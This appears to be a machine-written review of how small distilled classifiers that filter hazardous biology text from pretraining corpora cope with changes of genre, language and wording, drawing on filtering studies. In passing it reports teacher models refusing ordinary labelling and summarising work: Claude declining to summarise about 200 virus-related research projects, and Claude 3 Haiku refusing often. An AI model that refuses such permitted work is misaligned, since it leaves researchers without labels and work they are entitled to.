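# Robustness of distilled hazard classifiers to changes of domain, language and wording

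## How small hazard classifiers are made and used

A hazard classifier is a computer model that scores how likely a document is to contain knowledge useful for serious harm, such as making biological weapons. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, run these classifiers on the pretraining corpus, the text from which their models first learn. The corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, and a few of them are dangerous. The developers remove the documents with high scores and train the language model on the rest.

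Hazard classifiers are small because they have to run with little compute. Many are made by distillation, in which a large language model (the teacher) labels a sample of documents as hazardous or harmless, and a much smaller model (the student) learns to reproduce those labels. The student then scores a whole corpus, which may include kinds of text that the sample lacked, such as patents, forum posts, other languages and reworded passages. Developers can easily overlook errors on such text because they seldom have labels for it.

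### Why developers filter

Knowledge is hard to remove from a language model after training. A developer can teach a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make it up, users can change it too. Fine-tuning (a short round of further training) can often undo such protections cheaply, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

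Filtering training data tends to give longer-lasting protection than earlier safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered text, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats, over ten times what earlier safeguards withstood. They could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for models that read protein sequences. After viral proteins were removed from the training data, fine-tuning on the removed virus families restored the lost performance for about 80 dollars of computing, even in the largest model.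 The paper counts pretraining filtering among the most common safeguards for open-weight language models.

Outsiders know little about how the largest companies filter. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the big developers reveal very little about their pretraining. OpenAI does say that for its open-weight gpt-oss models it reused the earlier GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content. Some developers do not yet filter for hazardous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for later.

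### Why a small model does the reading

Using the teacher to filter all the training text would take too much computation. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a model with P parameters needs about 2PD operations to read D tokens once. Their teacher, Llama 3.3 70B, has 70 billion parameters, so it would need about 7.7 × 10²² operations to read their 550 billion tokens of training text. That is roughly two and a half times the 3.14 × 10²² operations used to train their language model. Their most computationally demanding filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the training run, including the teacher's labelling and the student's training.

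A small classifier can be only slightly less accurate than a large one. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, found that a small fine-tuned classifier was nearly as accurate as a large prompted one on synthetic test documents. They used the small one because the large one cost too much to run over the corpus.

### From sample to filtered corpus

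The developer first chooses documents to label. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and assembled 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic papers and the rest web pages. The student learns the boundary between the two classes only from this labelled sample.

The training examples then need labels. Experts can supply them, but expert time is scarce, so most developers use a teacher model with a written definition of what counts as hazardous. Rathi and Radford used Claude Sonnet 4 to label documents, while O'Brien and colleagues combined expert-selected papers with web pages labeled by a teacher. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies getting good labels at scale as the critical difficulty of the whole approach. The student learns to reproduce any errors in the teacher's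 labels.

The student itself has two parts. An encoder, which is a network already trained on a large body of text, turns a document x into a list of numbers h(x). A final layer turns those numbers into a score between 0 and 1:

s(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b)

Here w holds one weight for each number in the list, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any value to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the scores fit the labels. Rathi and Radford fitted only this last layer and left the encoder unchanged. They hoped this would make the student less likely to rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the sample but are unrelated to what they wanted to detect. O'Brien and colleagues instead adjusted every weight of ModernBERT-Large, a general-purpose encoder with 395 million parameters.

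A better encoder does not always make up for bad labels. Rathi and Radford used a deliberately weak classifier to label documents, then trained a student with a stronger encoder on those labels. The student performed worse than the weak classifier. When they repeated the experiment with labels for single tokens, the student performed better than the classifier that had labelled its data, so the problem seems to be with whole-document labels, which most hazard filters use.

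A score is not yet a decision. The developer has to set a threshold, the score at or above which a document goes. Practice varies a good deal:

- Rathi and Radford, in their main experiments, took the threshold that gave the best balance of errors on held-out documents.
- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, ranked documents by medical content and removed the highest-scoring ones until these made up 20% of all tokens.
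- O'Brien and colleagues settled on 0.0105, which cut about 5% of the documents in the last stage of training. At 0.5 the same student cut about 2%.

When scanning the pretraining data, O'Brien and colleagues used the student to score only documents that contained at least two of the 6,178 terms on a keyword list. More than 90% of the documents were kept without being scored, which saved a great deal of computing. However, a hazardous document that uses unlisted words or another language can get through however good the student is. ModernBERT takes in at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so the developers cut longer documents into chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk exceeded the threshold. This makes false alarms more likely for long documents. If each harmless chunk had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a harmless ten-chunk document would have a nearly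 10% chance of being flagged.

Finally the developer removes the flagged documents and, usually, fills the gap with others so that the amount of training text stays the same.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a corpus of 10,000 documents contains 100 hazardous ones. These invented counts show what a fairly good classifier might do with it.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
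| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Prevalence, the share of documents that are hazardous, is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Recall, the share of hazardous documents that the classifier flags, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless documents that it flags, is 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision, the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, is 90 out of 288, or about 31%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.46 here.

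Now give the same classifier a test set of 5,000 hazardous and 5,000 harmless documents. With recall and false-positive rate unchanged, it flags 4,500 of the first and 100 of the second. Precision rises to 98% and F1 to 0.94, although nothing about the classifier has changed. With prevalence π, recall r and false-positive rate f, the general rule is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Rathi and Radford report an F1 score of 0.941 for their document classifier, and Chen and colleagues report 0.94 for their small classifier. Readers can infer little from such scores about how much harmless text a filter will remove from a real corpus unless they know what share of the test set was hazardous.

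The choice of test documents can matter as much as their proportions. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list had a precision of 58% on expert-labelled papers and related documents. When they added web pages that the teacher had labelled, precision fell to 44%, while recall stayed at 98%. But they had drawn those pages from documents that the keyword list had already flagged, so every harmless page among them necessarily counted as a false alarm, and the 44% figure does not estimate precision on the open web.

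A filter's errors either leave hazardous knowledge in the corpus or remove useful text. The filter of O'Brien and colleagues, for example, removed a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19. Lowering the threshold catches more hazardous documents but also removes more useful ones. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their token classifier's labels at random, even a slight rise in error made filtering much less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by filtering more aggressively and training larger models, but the aggressive filtering also made the models somewhat worse at everything else.

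### Three ways in which target text can differ

All these figures describe the classifier on one collection, which may differ from the target text, the documents that the student scores in use. The label y is 1 if a document x belongs to the class sought and 0 if it does not. Then p(x) describes which documents occur and how often, p(y) describes how common each label is, and p(y|x) describes which label a given document should have. An example is a student that picks out recipes containing nuts, with a labelled sample of present-day English food blogs.

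- The texts differ: p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. The student moves on to cookbooks from 1900, whose recipes read quite differently, though walnuts are still nuts. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
- The share of each class differs: p(y) changes, while the texts within each class, p(x|y), look as they did. In December the blogs carry more nut recipes than in June, of the same sort as before. This is label shift.
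- The same text deserves a different label: p(y|x) changes. A school decides that coconut counts as a nut, and a recipe for macaroons needs a new label without a word of it having changed. This is concept shift.

Different kinds of shift need different remedies. Under pure label shift, recall and the false-positive rate at a given threshold stay the same and only precision changes, so a new threshold may be enough. Concept shift makes some of the old labels wrong, so someone has to correct them. Covariate shift can harm a student because it was fitted only to the documents in the sample, and a shortcut that worked there may fail elsewhere. A student that had learned the true rule for all possible texts would be unaffected.

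Domain shift, a change of subject, source or genre, usually mixes the first two kinds. A virology archive reads differently from a cookery forum and also holds far more hazardous documents. Domain shift can also involve concept shift if the new corpus comes with a new definition of hazard. Language shift is mostly covariate shift, since a faithful translation of a dangerous protocol is as dangerous as the original. The teacher may still label the translation differently, which changes the training label even though the hazard is the same. Paraphrase shift, where the wording changes and the hazardous content stays, is covariate shift by definition. A rewrite that drops the dangerous detail is not paraphrase shift, because its correct label is different.

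### Evidence from neighbouring classifiers

Few groups have published measurements on hazard filters, so some of the evidence on how they handle changes of domain, language and wording has to come from classifiers built for other purposes. The most similar are the medical filters of Rathi and Radford and of Glarou and Jaggi, which score whole documents for medical knowledge and are used to keep that knowledge out of a model. Unlike medicine, however, hazardous biology is an uncommon subject with little labelled text.

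Quality classifiers, which score how educational or well written a page is, work on the same scale as hazard classifiers and often learn from a teacher in the same way. They are therefore good evidence of how a small student model handles unfamiliar genres. However, missed pages matter more for a hazard filter, which has to catch nearly all of a rare class, than for a quality filter, where a few dull pages getting through hardly matter.

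Toxicity classifiers detect abuse, threats and hatred, and they rely on tone and word choice for much of their signal. A laboratory protocol can be dangerous even when its wording is polite. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built a broader filter that scores web text from 0 to 5 for harms ranging from harassment to malware. They used the higher of two classifiers' scores to reduce the amount of harmful text missed. They also note that a toxicity classifier from 2019 is still used to build modern corpora. When toxicity classifiers fail on other languages, the failures are evidence about encoders that hazard filters may also use, but hazard filters may not fail to the same degree.

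Prompt-safety classifiers screen requests to a chatbot, which are usually short and often have to be judged by what the user wants, whereas document filters judge a text by what it contains. Users can also reword a blocked request and try again, while most authors of papers and web pages did not write with a filter in mind. Success rates for deliberate rewording of prompts therefore probably overstate how often a document filter would miss hazardous text because of its ordinary wording. However, a document filter's mistakes are harder to correct. An operator can update a prompt classifier overnight, but updating a document filter does not change a language model that has already been trained on a hazardous paper.

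## What the labelled sample leaves out

A student learns what hazardous text looks like only from its labelled sample. Before training, developers pick a corpus, choose which of its documents to label, and often add altered copies of documents they already have. Each step can leave out a kind of text that the student will later have to classify.

O'Brien and colleagues took the web pages in their sample from DCLM, an English-only collection that another model had already filtered for quality. The sample therefore could not include a page in Russian and was unlikely to include a badly written forum post. This does little harm when the student classifies pages from DCLM, because such pages are missing there too. But O'Brien and colleagues also ran the student on the text for the last stage of training, and fewer than a quarter of those 89 million documents came from DCLM. More than a third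 were instructions with model answers, or questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites, and the researchers had sampled neither source for labelling.

### Rare text in a random sample

The simplest plan is to label pages at random. The average number of hazardous documents of a given kind in such a sample is

expected positives = N × q × π

where N is the number of pages labelled, q is the share of pages that are of that kind, and π is the prevalence within the kind.

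Suppose a developer labels 100,000 random pages, 2% of pages are scientific papers, and 0.5% of those papers are hazardous. The sample would contain about 2,000 papers, of which 10 on average would be hazardous. Suppose also that 0.1% of pages are in a particular language, and 0.1% of those pages are hazardous. The sample would contain about 100 pages in that language and on average 0.1 hazardous ones, so about nine in ten such samples would contain none. The developer would have to label 3 million pages for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

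Ten hazardous papers are also a small sample. The benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues used divides its biology section into six topics, which leaves fewer than two papers per topic. If the developer uses 80% of the papers for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for the final test, the student trains on only eight papers and is tested on one, so its measured recall on papers can only be 0% or 100%.

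Random labelling is practical for a common subject. Glarou and Jaggi had a teacher, Qwen3-30B, label 50,000 random pages as medical or not, taking the majority of five answers. Their reported precision and recall at each of two thresholds imply that roughly 9% of the text is medical, which would be about 4,500 pages. Even so, the student reached an F1 score of only 0.78 on test pages from the same corpus. The teacher scored 0.89 on 300 documents the researchers labelled by hand. If only 0.1% of pages were medical, the same sample would contain about 50 positives, and the researchers would have had to label 4.5 million pages to find 4,500.

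### How O'Brien and colleagues built their sample

Hazardous biology is too rare for that approach, so O'Brien and colleagues began with papers that experts had already sorted. The papers came from WMDP, a public benchmark that tests models on knowledge related to weapons. WMDP has two collections of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. One contains 24,453 papers on topics close to biological weapons, including papers used to write the benchmark's questions. The other contains 66,360 papers on general biology. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, which helps explain why other researchers reuse them.

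The "hazardous" papers in these collections are fairly harmless stand-ins, which O'Brien and colleagues call proxy documents, so the sample leaves out the most dangerous text by design. WMDP also used keywords to keep papers on the benchmark's topics out of the general collection. This makes the labels cleaner, but it probably removes many of the harmless papers that most resemble hazardous ones, such as a routine study of a dangerous virus. A student trained only on these papers would have few examples near the boundary between hazardous and harmless text.

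O'Brien and colleagues themselves warn of a different problem. Nearly everything in the collections is a scientific paper, whereas the same knowledge could turn up in a lecture transcript, a news article or an exam question. A classifier trained on papers, they say, may not generalise to such text. They took three countermeasures:

- **Rewrites.** Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, produced three rewrites of every hazardous paper and of a sample of the general biology papers, in the form of a lecture transcript, an exam or an article. The researchers kept all versions of a paper on the same side of the split between training and test documents, so the student could not gain by recognising a paper it had already seen.
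- **Other subjects.** They added documents on offensive cybersecurity, economics, physics, chemistry and law as harmless examples.
- **Web pages.** Their teacher, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled about 75,000 pages from DCLM. They had first adjusted its prompt to do well on validation documents. These were presumably still all papers and rewrites at that point, so the teacher's instructions may suit papers better than web pages.

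The resulting training set has 198,184 documents. The validation and test sets have about 30,000 each.

| Training documents | Hazardous | Harmless | Share hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled documents | 15,231 | 59,041 | 21% |
| Rewrites | 45,801 | 18,575 | 71% |
| Web pages labelled by the teacher | 6,485 | 53,051 | 11% |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 | 34% |

By O'Brien and colleagues' counts, fewer than one in ten of the hazardous documents are real web pages. The rest are 15,231 papers and rewrites of those papers. The rewrites add new genres but hardly any new content, so a dangerous technique that none of the papers describes can enter the sample only through the 6,485 web pages.

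The examples labelled harmless also limit where the student can be used. Labelling offensive cybersecurity as harmless is correct for a biology filter, but a developer who wanted to catch every kind of dangerous knowledge could not reuse this student, because it has learned to let through instructions for computer attacks.

### The keyword list as a gate

The teacher labelled only web pages that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. To make the list, O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B pick scientific terms unlikely to appear in general text from the 15,231 hazardous training papers. In a second round, the model checked that each term was relevant to biological risk by itself. The researchers then dropped terms that were common throughout biology, keeping those with at least 40% of their occurrences in hazardous papers. Typical terms on the list are "phlebovirus" and "Dulbecco's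 modified Eagle medium", a liquid for growing cells. The list therefore reflects the vocabulary of English research papers.

It makes sense to label pages that pass the gate, because only about 8.4% of the pages in the pretraining corpus do. Among the labelled pages that had passed, the teacher marked 8,538 as hazardous. If those pages are typical, the same number of pages drawn at random from the corpus as had passed the gate and been labelled would have included about 720 hazardous pages that the list can catch, plus any that it misses. The gate thus made the teacher's work roughly twelve times as productive. Labelling these pages also suits the way the researchers use the student, which scores only documents that the list has flagged.

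The list misses some hazardous text, such as a page that explains a method in everyday words. Such a page passes the filter unchecked, and because the teacher never labels it, it is absent from both the student's training data and the test set. The list also misses much text in other languages. Some technical names would still match in a Spanish text, but probably few would in a Russian one. DCLM contains little text in other languages, but a developer who used the same method on a multilingual corpus would have almost no labelled pages in some languages, even if the teacher could label them well.

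The list's recall on ordinary web text is unknown. O'Brien and colleagues take its 98% recall in tests as a sign that the filter probably catches the vast majority of hazardous documents, but the list had already flagged every web page in the test set. Recall on the 1,027 hazardous web pages was therefore bound to be 100%, which is why adding them raised overall recall slightly, from 98.02% to 98.21%. The other hazardous documents in the test set were papers from the collection that supplied the list's terms, and rewrites of those papers.

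Even a low rate of misses could matter, because nearly all the documents are unflagged. The pretraining corpus has about 410 million documents, and the list leaves some 375 million of them unflagged. If one in 10,000 of those were hazardous (an invented rate), about 37,500 hazardous documents would stay in the corpus. A developer who checked 10,000 unflagged documents would find one hazardous document on average.

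### When the source gives away the label

A sample can include every kind of text and still mislead the student. If most documents from one source are hazardous and most from another are harmless, the student can do well in training by learning to recognise the source. This shortcut, called confounding by source, fails on a source with a different mix of hazardous and harmless text.

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, give an example from medicine. A classifier learns to find mentions of substance abuse in notes from two hospitals, one of which supplied notes that it had picked because they were likely to contain such mentions. The classifier learns to associate that hospital's habits of writing with substance abuse. When the hospital later sends its ordinary notes, the classifier finds too many cases. In symbols, let z be the source of a document, y its label, and "style"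 any features of the text that have nothing to do with the label. Then

p(y | style) = Σ p(y | z) · p(z | style), summed over the sources z

A student classifier could identify a document's source from its style alone, then predict the label from how often documents from that source were hazardous in the sample. These predictions can fail if the prevalence within sources changes, even if the overall prevalence stays the same.

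In O'Brien and colleagues' training set, 71% of the rewrites are hazardous, compared with 11% of the web pages. The gap arises because the researchers rewrote every hazardous paper but only a sample of the harmless ones. They do not report these shares or test whether the difference affects the student model.

A rough calculation suggests that style could determine whether a document is removed. The odds that a document is hazardous are about 2.5 to 1 among the rewrites and 0.12 to 1 among the web pages, a ratio of about 20. If a text's content, apart from its style, multiplies the odds of hazard by five, a student that weighed the evidence exactly as it occurs in the sample would score the text 0.92 in the style of a rewrite and 0.38 in the style of a web page. At the usual threshold of 0.5, a developer would remove the first and keep the second. O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of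 0.0105, which would remove both. In their filter, relying on style would therefore be more likely to cause false alarms, for example on harmless exam questions or lecture notes in the tidy style of a small language model. The 18,575 harmless rewrites make style a less reliable clue, but they are too few to make it useless.

Their test set would not expose the problem, because it has much the same pattern. About 58% of its rewrites are hazardous, compared with 13% of its web pages, so a student that relied on style would still score better by doing so.

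Source and label are more closely linked in the sample behind the broader filter of Maini and colleagues. They took 30,000 random pages from the web corpus FineWeb, most of them safe, and added 9,000 toxic texts, 3,000 each from the forum 4chan, a collection of machine-generated hate speech and a collection of online comments. (Elsewhere the paper describes the classifier as trained on 10,000 labelled examples.) Since they chose all 9,000 for being unsafe, a student could learn that anything written like a forum post is harmful. The filter's scoring rules give the highest score to instructions for harmful acts as well as to hate speech, but calm technical instructions are probably uncommon in the three added sources. The student must therefore learn to recognise them mainly from the 30,000 random pages, which would include about 30 examples at a prevalence of 0.1%.

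Maini and colleagues gave unsafe examples more weight during training, by a factor of 100 for the larger encoders. This can raise recall on the kinds of harm in the sample, but it does not add examples of the missing kinds. Any such gaps remain when others reuse the classifier. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran it over about 500 million documents from a different corpus, Dolma 3, and treated those scoring 3 or more as harmful. The documents treated as harmful made up 5.5% of the tokens.

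Rathi and Radford drew their papers and books in equal parts from seven collections, including PubMed, the medical preprint server medRxiv, Project Gutenberg's old books and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This gives variety, but it also lets a student model classify documents by source, treating all philosophy as non-medical and everything on medRxiv as medical. Their final test set does not reward this shortcut, because all of it comes from one web corpus. However, it also does not measure errors on papers, which made up about three quarters of the labelled documents.

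### How much the shortcut costs, and what removes it

Tan and colleagues measured confounding by source in classifiers of hate speech and clinical notes. They trained each classifier on two sources, with positives about four times as common in one as in the other, then tested it with the ratio reversed. The overall shares of positives and of each source stayed the same. In the group of documents where the classifier did worst, its accuracy was 51% for hate speech, 37% for predicting deaths from hospital notes, and 83% for finding drug abuse, so the damage depends a good deal on the data.

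A complete reversal is more extreme than most changes in a hazard filter's input, and hate speech is easier to recognise by tone than a dangerous protocol is, so the experiments are better evidence that students take this shortcut than of how many errors it would cause in a hazard filter. Accuracy on the original mix was a poor guide to accuracy after the reversal, even between repeated runs of the same training method. But accuracy fell in a nearly straight line as the mix moved away from the training mix. A developer who has recorded the source of each document can therefore estimate how fast performance drops by recombining the existing test documents in different proportions, without paying for new labels.

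Simple remedies worked best when Tan and colleagues compared 17 methods with ordinary training. Many of the methods were elaborate schemes for making a classifier ignore the source, but the best on average was to discard documents until the label no longer depended on the source. This raised the worst-group figure on hate speech from 51% to 61%, with a spread of about 5 points between runs. Upsampling, which balances the sample by repeating documents instead of discarding them, gave 58%.

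Discarding documents is wasteful when hazardous examples are scarce. To make O'Brien and colleagues' rewrites and web pages 21% hazardous, like the expert-labelled documents, a developer would have to discard about 69,000 of the 198,184 training documents, including some 41,000 hazardous rewrites. Rewriting harmless documents at the same rate as hazardous ones would avoid most of that loss, but it would require about 159,000 more rewrites, and generating synthetic text already took half the computation behind the team's most demanding filter. It would also leave the hazardous share of the web pages unchanged, at about half that of the papers.

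## Scientific papers, patents and forum posts

O'Brien and colleagues took their text for the last stage of training from eight named collections. Their notes on what the filters removed from each collection are the closest thing to a test of a hazard classifier by genre. They compared two filters. One removed every document with at least two terms from the keyword list, or 9.36% of the 89 million documents. The other had the student score only those documents and removed 4.96% of the total. The filters therefore disagree only on documents that the keyword list flagged and the student did not.

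O'Brien and colleagues counted the documents removed from each collection and read several of them, picked at random. They did not measure error rates on this text because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. The lengths below are averages calculated from their totals.

| Collection | Documents (millions) | Average length (tokens) | What the removed documents tended to be |
|---|---|---|---|
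| Semantic Scholar (papers) | 31.1 | 370 | Biomedical, public health and virology papers |
| Flan (instructions with answers) | 28.6 | 290 | Few described: an article on Ebola, a false alarm about drought monitoring |
| DCLM (web pages) | 20.5 | 1,220 | Scientific papers, with false alarms on the economic and social effects of COVID-19 |
| Wikipedia | 6.2 | 600 | Articles on drugs and antimicrobial resistance, with false alarms on pandemics |
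| StackExchange (forum posts) | 2.5 | 570 | Mostly likely false alarms |

The other three collections held only 60,000 science questions with answers. The vast majority of the removed documents came from Semantic Scholar and DCLM. These descriptions are based on a handful of removed documents from each collection, so they can show false alarms but not hazardous text that the filters missed.

### Scientific papers

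Research papers follow a fixed order, use technical terms throughout and state a purpose near the top. The purpose is nearly always benign, such as developing a vaccine or improving diagnosis, while the details that someone could misuse tend to be in the methods section. A student classifier that relies on subject and vocabulary will therefore probably flag most hazardous papers, along with many harmless papers on the same subjects.

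The two removed papers that O'Brien and colleagues print fit this expectation. One is an abstract that reviews whether microbes help to cause Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. The other compares small RNA molecules in the blood of healthy people and hepatitis B patients. Neither contains a procedure someone could follow to cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues say their filters probably have high false-positive rates overall, but give no figure for papers.

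They offer two reasons why so many removals were papers: papers are a natural place to find dangerous technical knowledge, and they made up most of the student's labelled sample. The first would mean that the filter was working, and the second that the student might be reacting to academic style. The counts are consistent with both. Style alone is unlikely to explain the removals, since most of the original papers in the sample were harmless. The sample's shortage of harmless papers on dangerous subjects is a more likely cause.

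Most of the "papers" in the collection are probably only titles and abstracts. They average 370 tokens, which is about that length, and both printed examples consist of a title and abstract. An abstract can be harmless even when the full paper is not. If the labelled papers were mostly full texts, the student learned to associate certain subjects with hazard from documents that included the methods, and it may make the same association in abstracts that omit them. O'Brien and colleagues do not report separate results for abstracts and full texts.

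Papers can also be hard to label, because the teacher model may refuse to process the ones that matter most. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) describes a case from outside hazard filtering. The study needed summaries of 49,683 Japanese research projects to train a detector of AI-written text. Anthropic's language model Claude declined to summarise about 200 of the projects because they concerned viruses or other subjects with possible military uses.

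The study could easily do without the 200 refused projects, which were only 0.4% of the total, but a hazard classifier would need them. If one project in 200 were hazardous (an invented rate), the collection would contain about 250 hazardous projects, and 200 refusals could remove most of the examples that the student needs. Developers who use a teacher to label scientific text should count its refusals and have an expert or another model label those documents.

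Small classifiers can sort scientific abstracts fairly well when trained on enough labeled abstracts. *Accelerating Antibiotic Discovery with Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes filters for abstracts that link an organism to a natural compound. The researchers collected 10,000 abstracts, half of them from a database of such links, and had a language model label them.

| Classifier | Recall | Precision | F1 |
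|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (counts words) | 96.8% | 77.9% | 0.864 |
| BioBERT (encoder for biomedical text) | 89.8% | 91.6% | 0.906 |
| SciBERT (encoder for scientific text) | 91.1% | 88.3% | 0.897 |

The word counter found the largest number of relevant abstracts but also raised the most false alarms, much like O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list. The researchers could find many examples of their topic, and a model labelled them. Hazardous material is rarer and harder to distinguish from the material around it, so the figures are a better guide to what a student model can do under good conditions than to how a hazard filter would perform.

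### Forum posts

Forum posts are short and informal, and many make sense only alongside an earlier message. People often ask for a method without saying why they want it. A student trained on papers could miss a dangerous answer written in everyday words, or flag a harmless post because it contains a few technical terms.

O'Brien and colleagues saw the second mistake when they read some of the removed StackExchange posts and judged most of them to be likely false alarms. One poster asked what a "doublet" is in single-cell RNA sequencing, where two cells can end up in the data as one. Another asked how to protect a compiled program from reverse engineering, which has nothing to do with biology. The student flagged that post even though its training set included harmless cybersecurity documents.

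The two filters also disagreed most on StackExchange. The student let through a large share of the posts that the keyword list had flagged, whereas it mostly agreed with the list on papers and web pages. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the list's many false alarms on forum posts may explain this. If so, the student corrected a good part of the list's errors in a genre that nobody had sampled for its training.

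The low threshold of 0.0105 may explain some of the remaining false alarms, because even a low hazard score is enough to remove an unfamiliar kind of text. O'Brien and colleagues do not report what the same student removed from each collection at a threshold of 0.5.

False alarms on StackExchange did little harm in this case because its posts made up less than 3% of the documents. Missed hazards are a greater concern, and no one has counted them. StackExchange is also tidier than most forums because users edit one another's posts and vote on answers, and moderators close off-topic questions. A filter might do worse on a hobbyists' board full of slang, abbreviations and incomplete instructions.

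Broader filters may also misclassify forum posts. The forum posts that Maini and colleagues added to their sample were all toxic, so a developer who reuses their classifier should expect false alarms on rude but harmless posts.

### Patents

No one appears to have published a test of a hazard classifier on patents. None of O'Brien and colleagues' eight collections is a patent archive, so their notes do not help. Yet patents are common in open training corpora:

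- The Pile, an early open corpus, has a component called USPTO Backgrounds, after the United States Patent and Trademark Office. According to *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022), the office's archives hold the full text of all patents granted in the US from 1976 to September 2020.
- *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) lists 20.3 million USPTO documents that take up about 1,000 gigabytes before filtering, roughly an eighth of that corpus.
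- Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, count 200.5 billion tokens from the same office, a tenth of their corpus. They describe this text as the agency's actions from 2019 to 2022, so much of it may be official correspondence about applications and not patents themselves.

The USPTO patent documents in the Common Pile average about 49 kilobytes, ten times as much as the web pages in the same corpus. At four characters to a token, that is around 12,000 tokens, more than ModernBERT can process at once. A filter like O'Brien and colleagues' would have to split the typical patent into chunks, which would add to the risk of false alarms. *Unveiling Black-boxes* (2023), a study of patent classification, notes that patents contain irregular scientific terms and that their authors often use jargon to make an invention look new.

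The effect of all this on a hazard filter has to be inferred. Patent law requires applicants to explain how to carry out their invention, so a hazardous patent may hold more usable detail than the abstract of a paper on the same subject. A student classifier could miss such a patent if the applicant gives familiar things unfamiliar names. Applicants also tend to claim as many uses as they can, so a harmless patent for a filter or a coating may list dozens of viruses that it works against. That list would easily get the patent through a keyword gate and could raise the student's score. Both kinds of error seem likely, and there is no evidence on which would be more common.

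The Pile's patent component, as its name indicates, consists of background sections, which describe a problem and earlier attempts to solve it. The working detail usually comes later, so a developer who tested a filter only on background sections would learn little about its recall on full patents.

Existing patent classifiers sort by topic rather than hazard, but they show how a developer might collect labels. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) describes the US Patent and Trademark Office's classifier for patents on artificial intelligence. The office chose an initial set of positive examples by combining several systems of classification codes, then used patent families, codes and citations to find related patents. It drew negative examples at random from the remaining patents and trained the classifier on abstracts and claims. Staff checked a small share of the results by hand.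 The dataset covers 13.2 million patents and published applications.

A developer could use the codes that patent offices assign to subjects such as microbiology to find candidates for a hazard filter. But the codes don't show how dangerous a patent is. Random negatives would mostly be about engines, furniture or software, so a student could separate them from the positives by subject without learning anything about hazard. The sample would need harmless patents with the same codes as the hazardous ones, and someone would have to read them to tell the two apart.

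Some errors are acceptable in a commercial patent classifier but not in a hazard filter. *Improving Patent Mining and Relevance Classification using Transformers* (Ding, Vermeiren et al., 2021) describes an industrial system that selects a limited number of patents for experts to analyse. If it selects an irrelevant patent, an expert loses a few minutes. When a training-data filter flags a patent by mistake, the patent is usually removed without anyone reading it.

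### Historical and scanned text

Old books and newspapers are scarce in web corpora, but open corpora contain many of them because their copyright has expired. Cultural collections, made up mostly of these texts, account for 44% of the tokens in Common Corpus. Langlais and colleagues found that Common Corpus and the thousand largest sites in FineWeb had less than 2% of pages in common. A labelled sample of web pages would therefore contain very little text from old books and newspapers.

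The best evidence on such text comes from a toxicity classifier. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, ran an existing classifier, trained on modern web text, on a sample from Common Corpus and read the passages with the highest scores. Many were not toxic by their standards. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier gave:

- 0.99 to an account, in a literary style, of a drunken man who killed his mother
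- 0.99 to a passage from the Bible about which foods are permitted
- 0.97 to a French text about inscriptions on church bells, much of it in capital letters and full of scanning errors

Arnett and colleagues say these mistakes arose because the classifier reacted to words such as "fear" and "army" wherever they occurred and tended to give higher scores to text with many capital letters. They suspect that archaic language explains the score for the Bible passage. Like O'Brien and colleagues, they looked at flagged text and did not measure how often the classifier was wrong.

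A hazard filter would probably raise fewer false alarms of this sort, because old newspapers contain a lot of violence but little virology. The main danger with a keyword gate like O'Brien and colleagues' is missing hazardous documents. Scanned text passes through optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns images of pages into letters, and a misread term no longer matches the list. Langlais and colleagues discuss a French newspaper from 1793 for which the national library estimates that 85% of the words are correct. At that rate, a two-word term is read correctly with a probability of about 0.72, if errors are independent. A document that contains two such terms once each would then pass the gate and reach the student about 52% of the time. Longer documents that repeat their terms would pass more often. Outdated names for diseases and chemicals would cause further misses.

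Arnett and colleagues responded by training a new classifier, Celadon, on historical text. It scores five kinds of content from 0 to 3: bias about race or origin, about gender or sexuality, about religion and about ability, and violence. They built it by distillation:

1. They scored a small set of texts by hand, 15 at most, to have something to compare a teacher with.
2. They tried three teachers. Claude 3 Haiku refused most often and tended to score too high, while GPT-3.5 tended to score too low. Llama 3.1 agreed best with the human scores.
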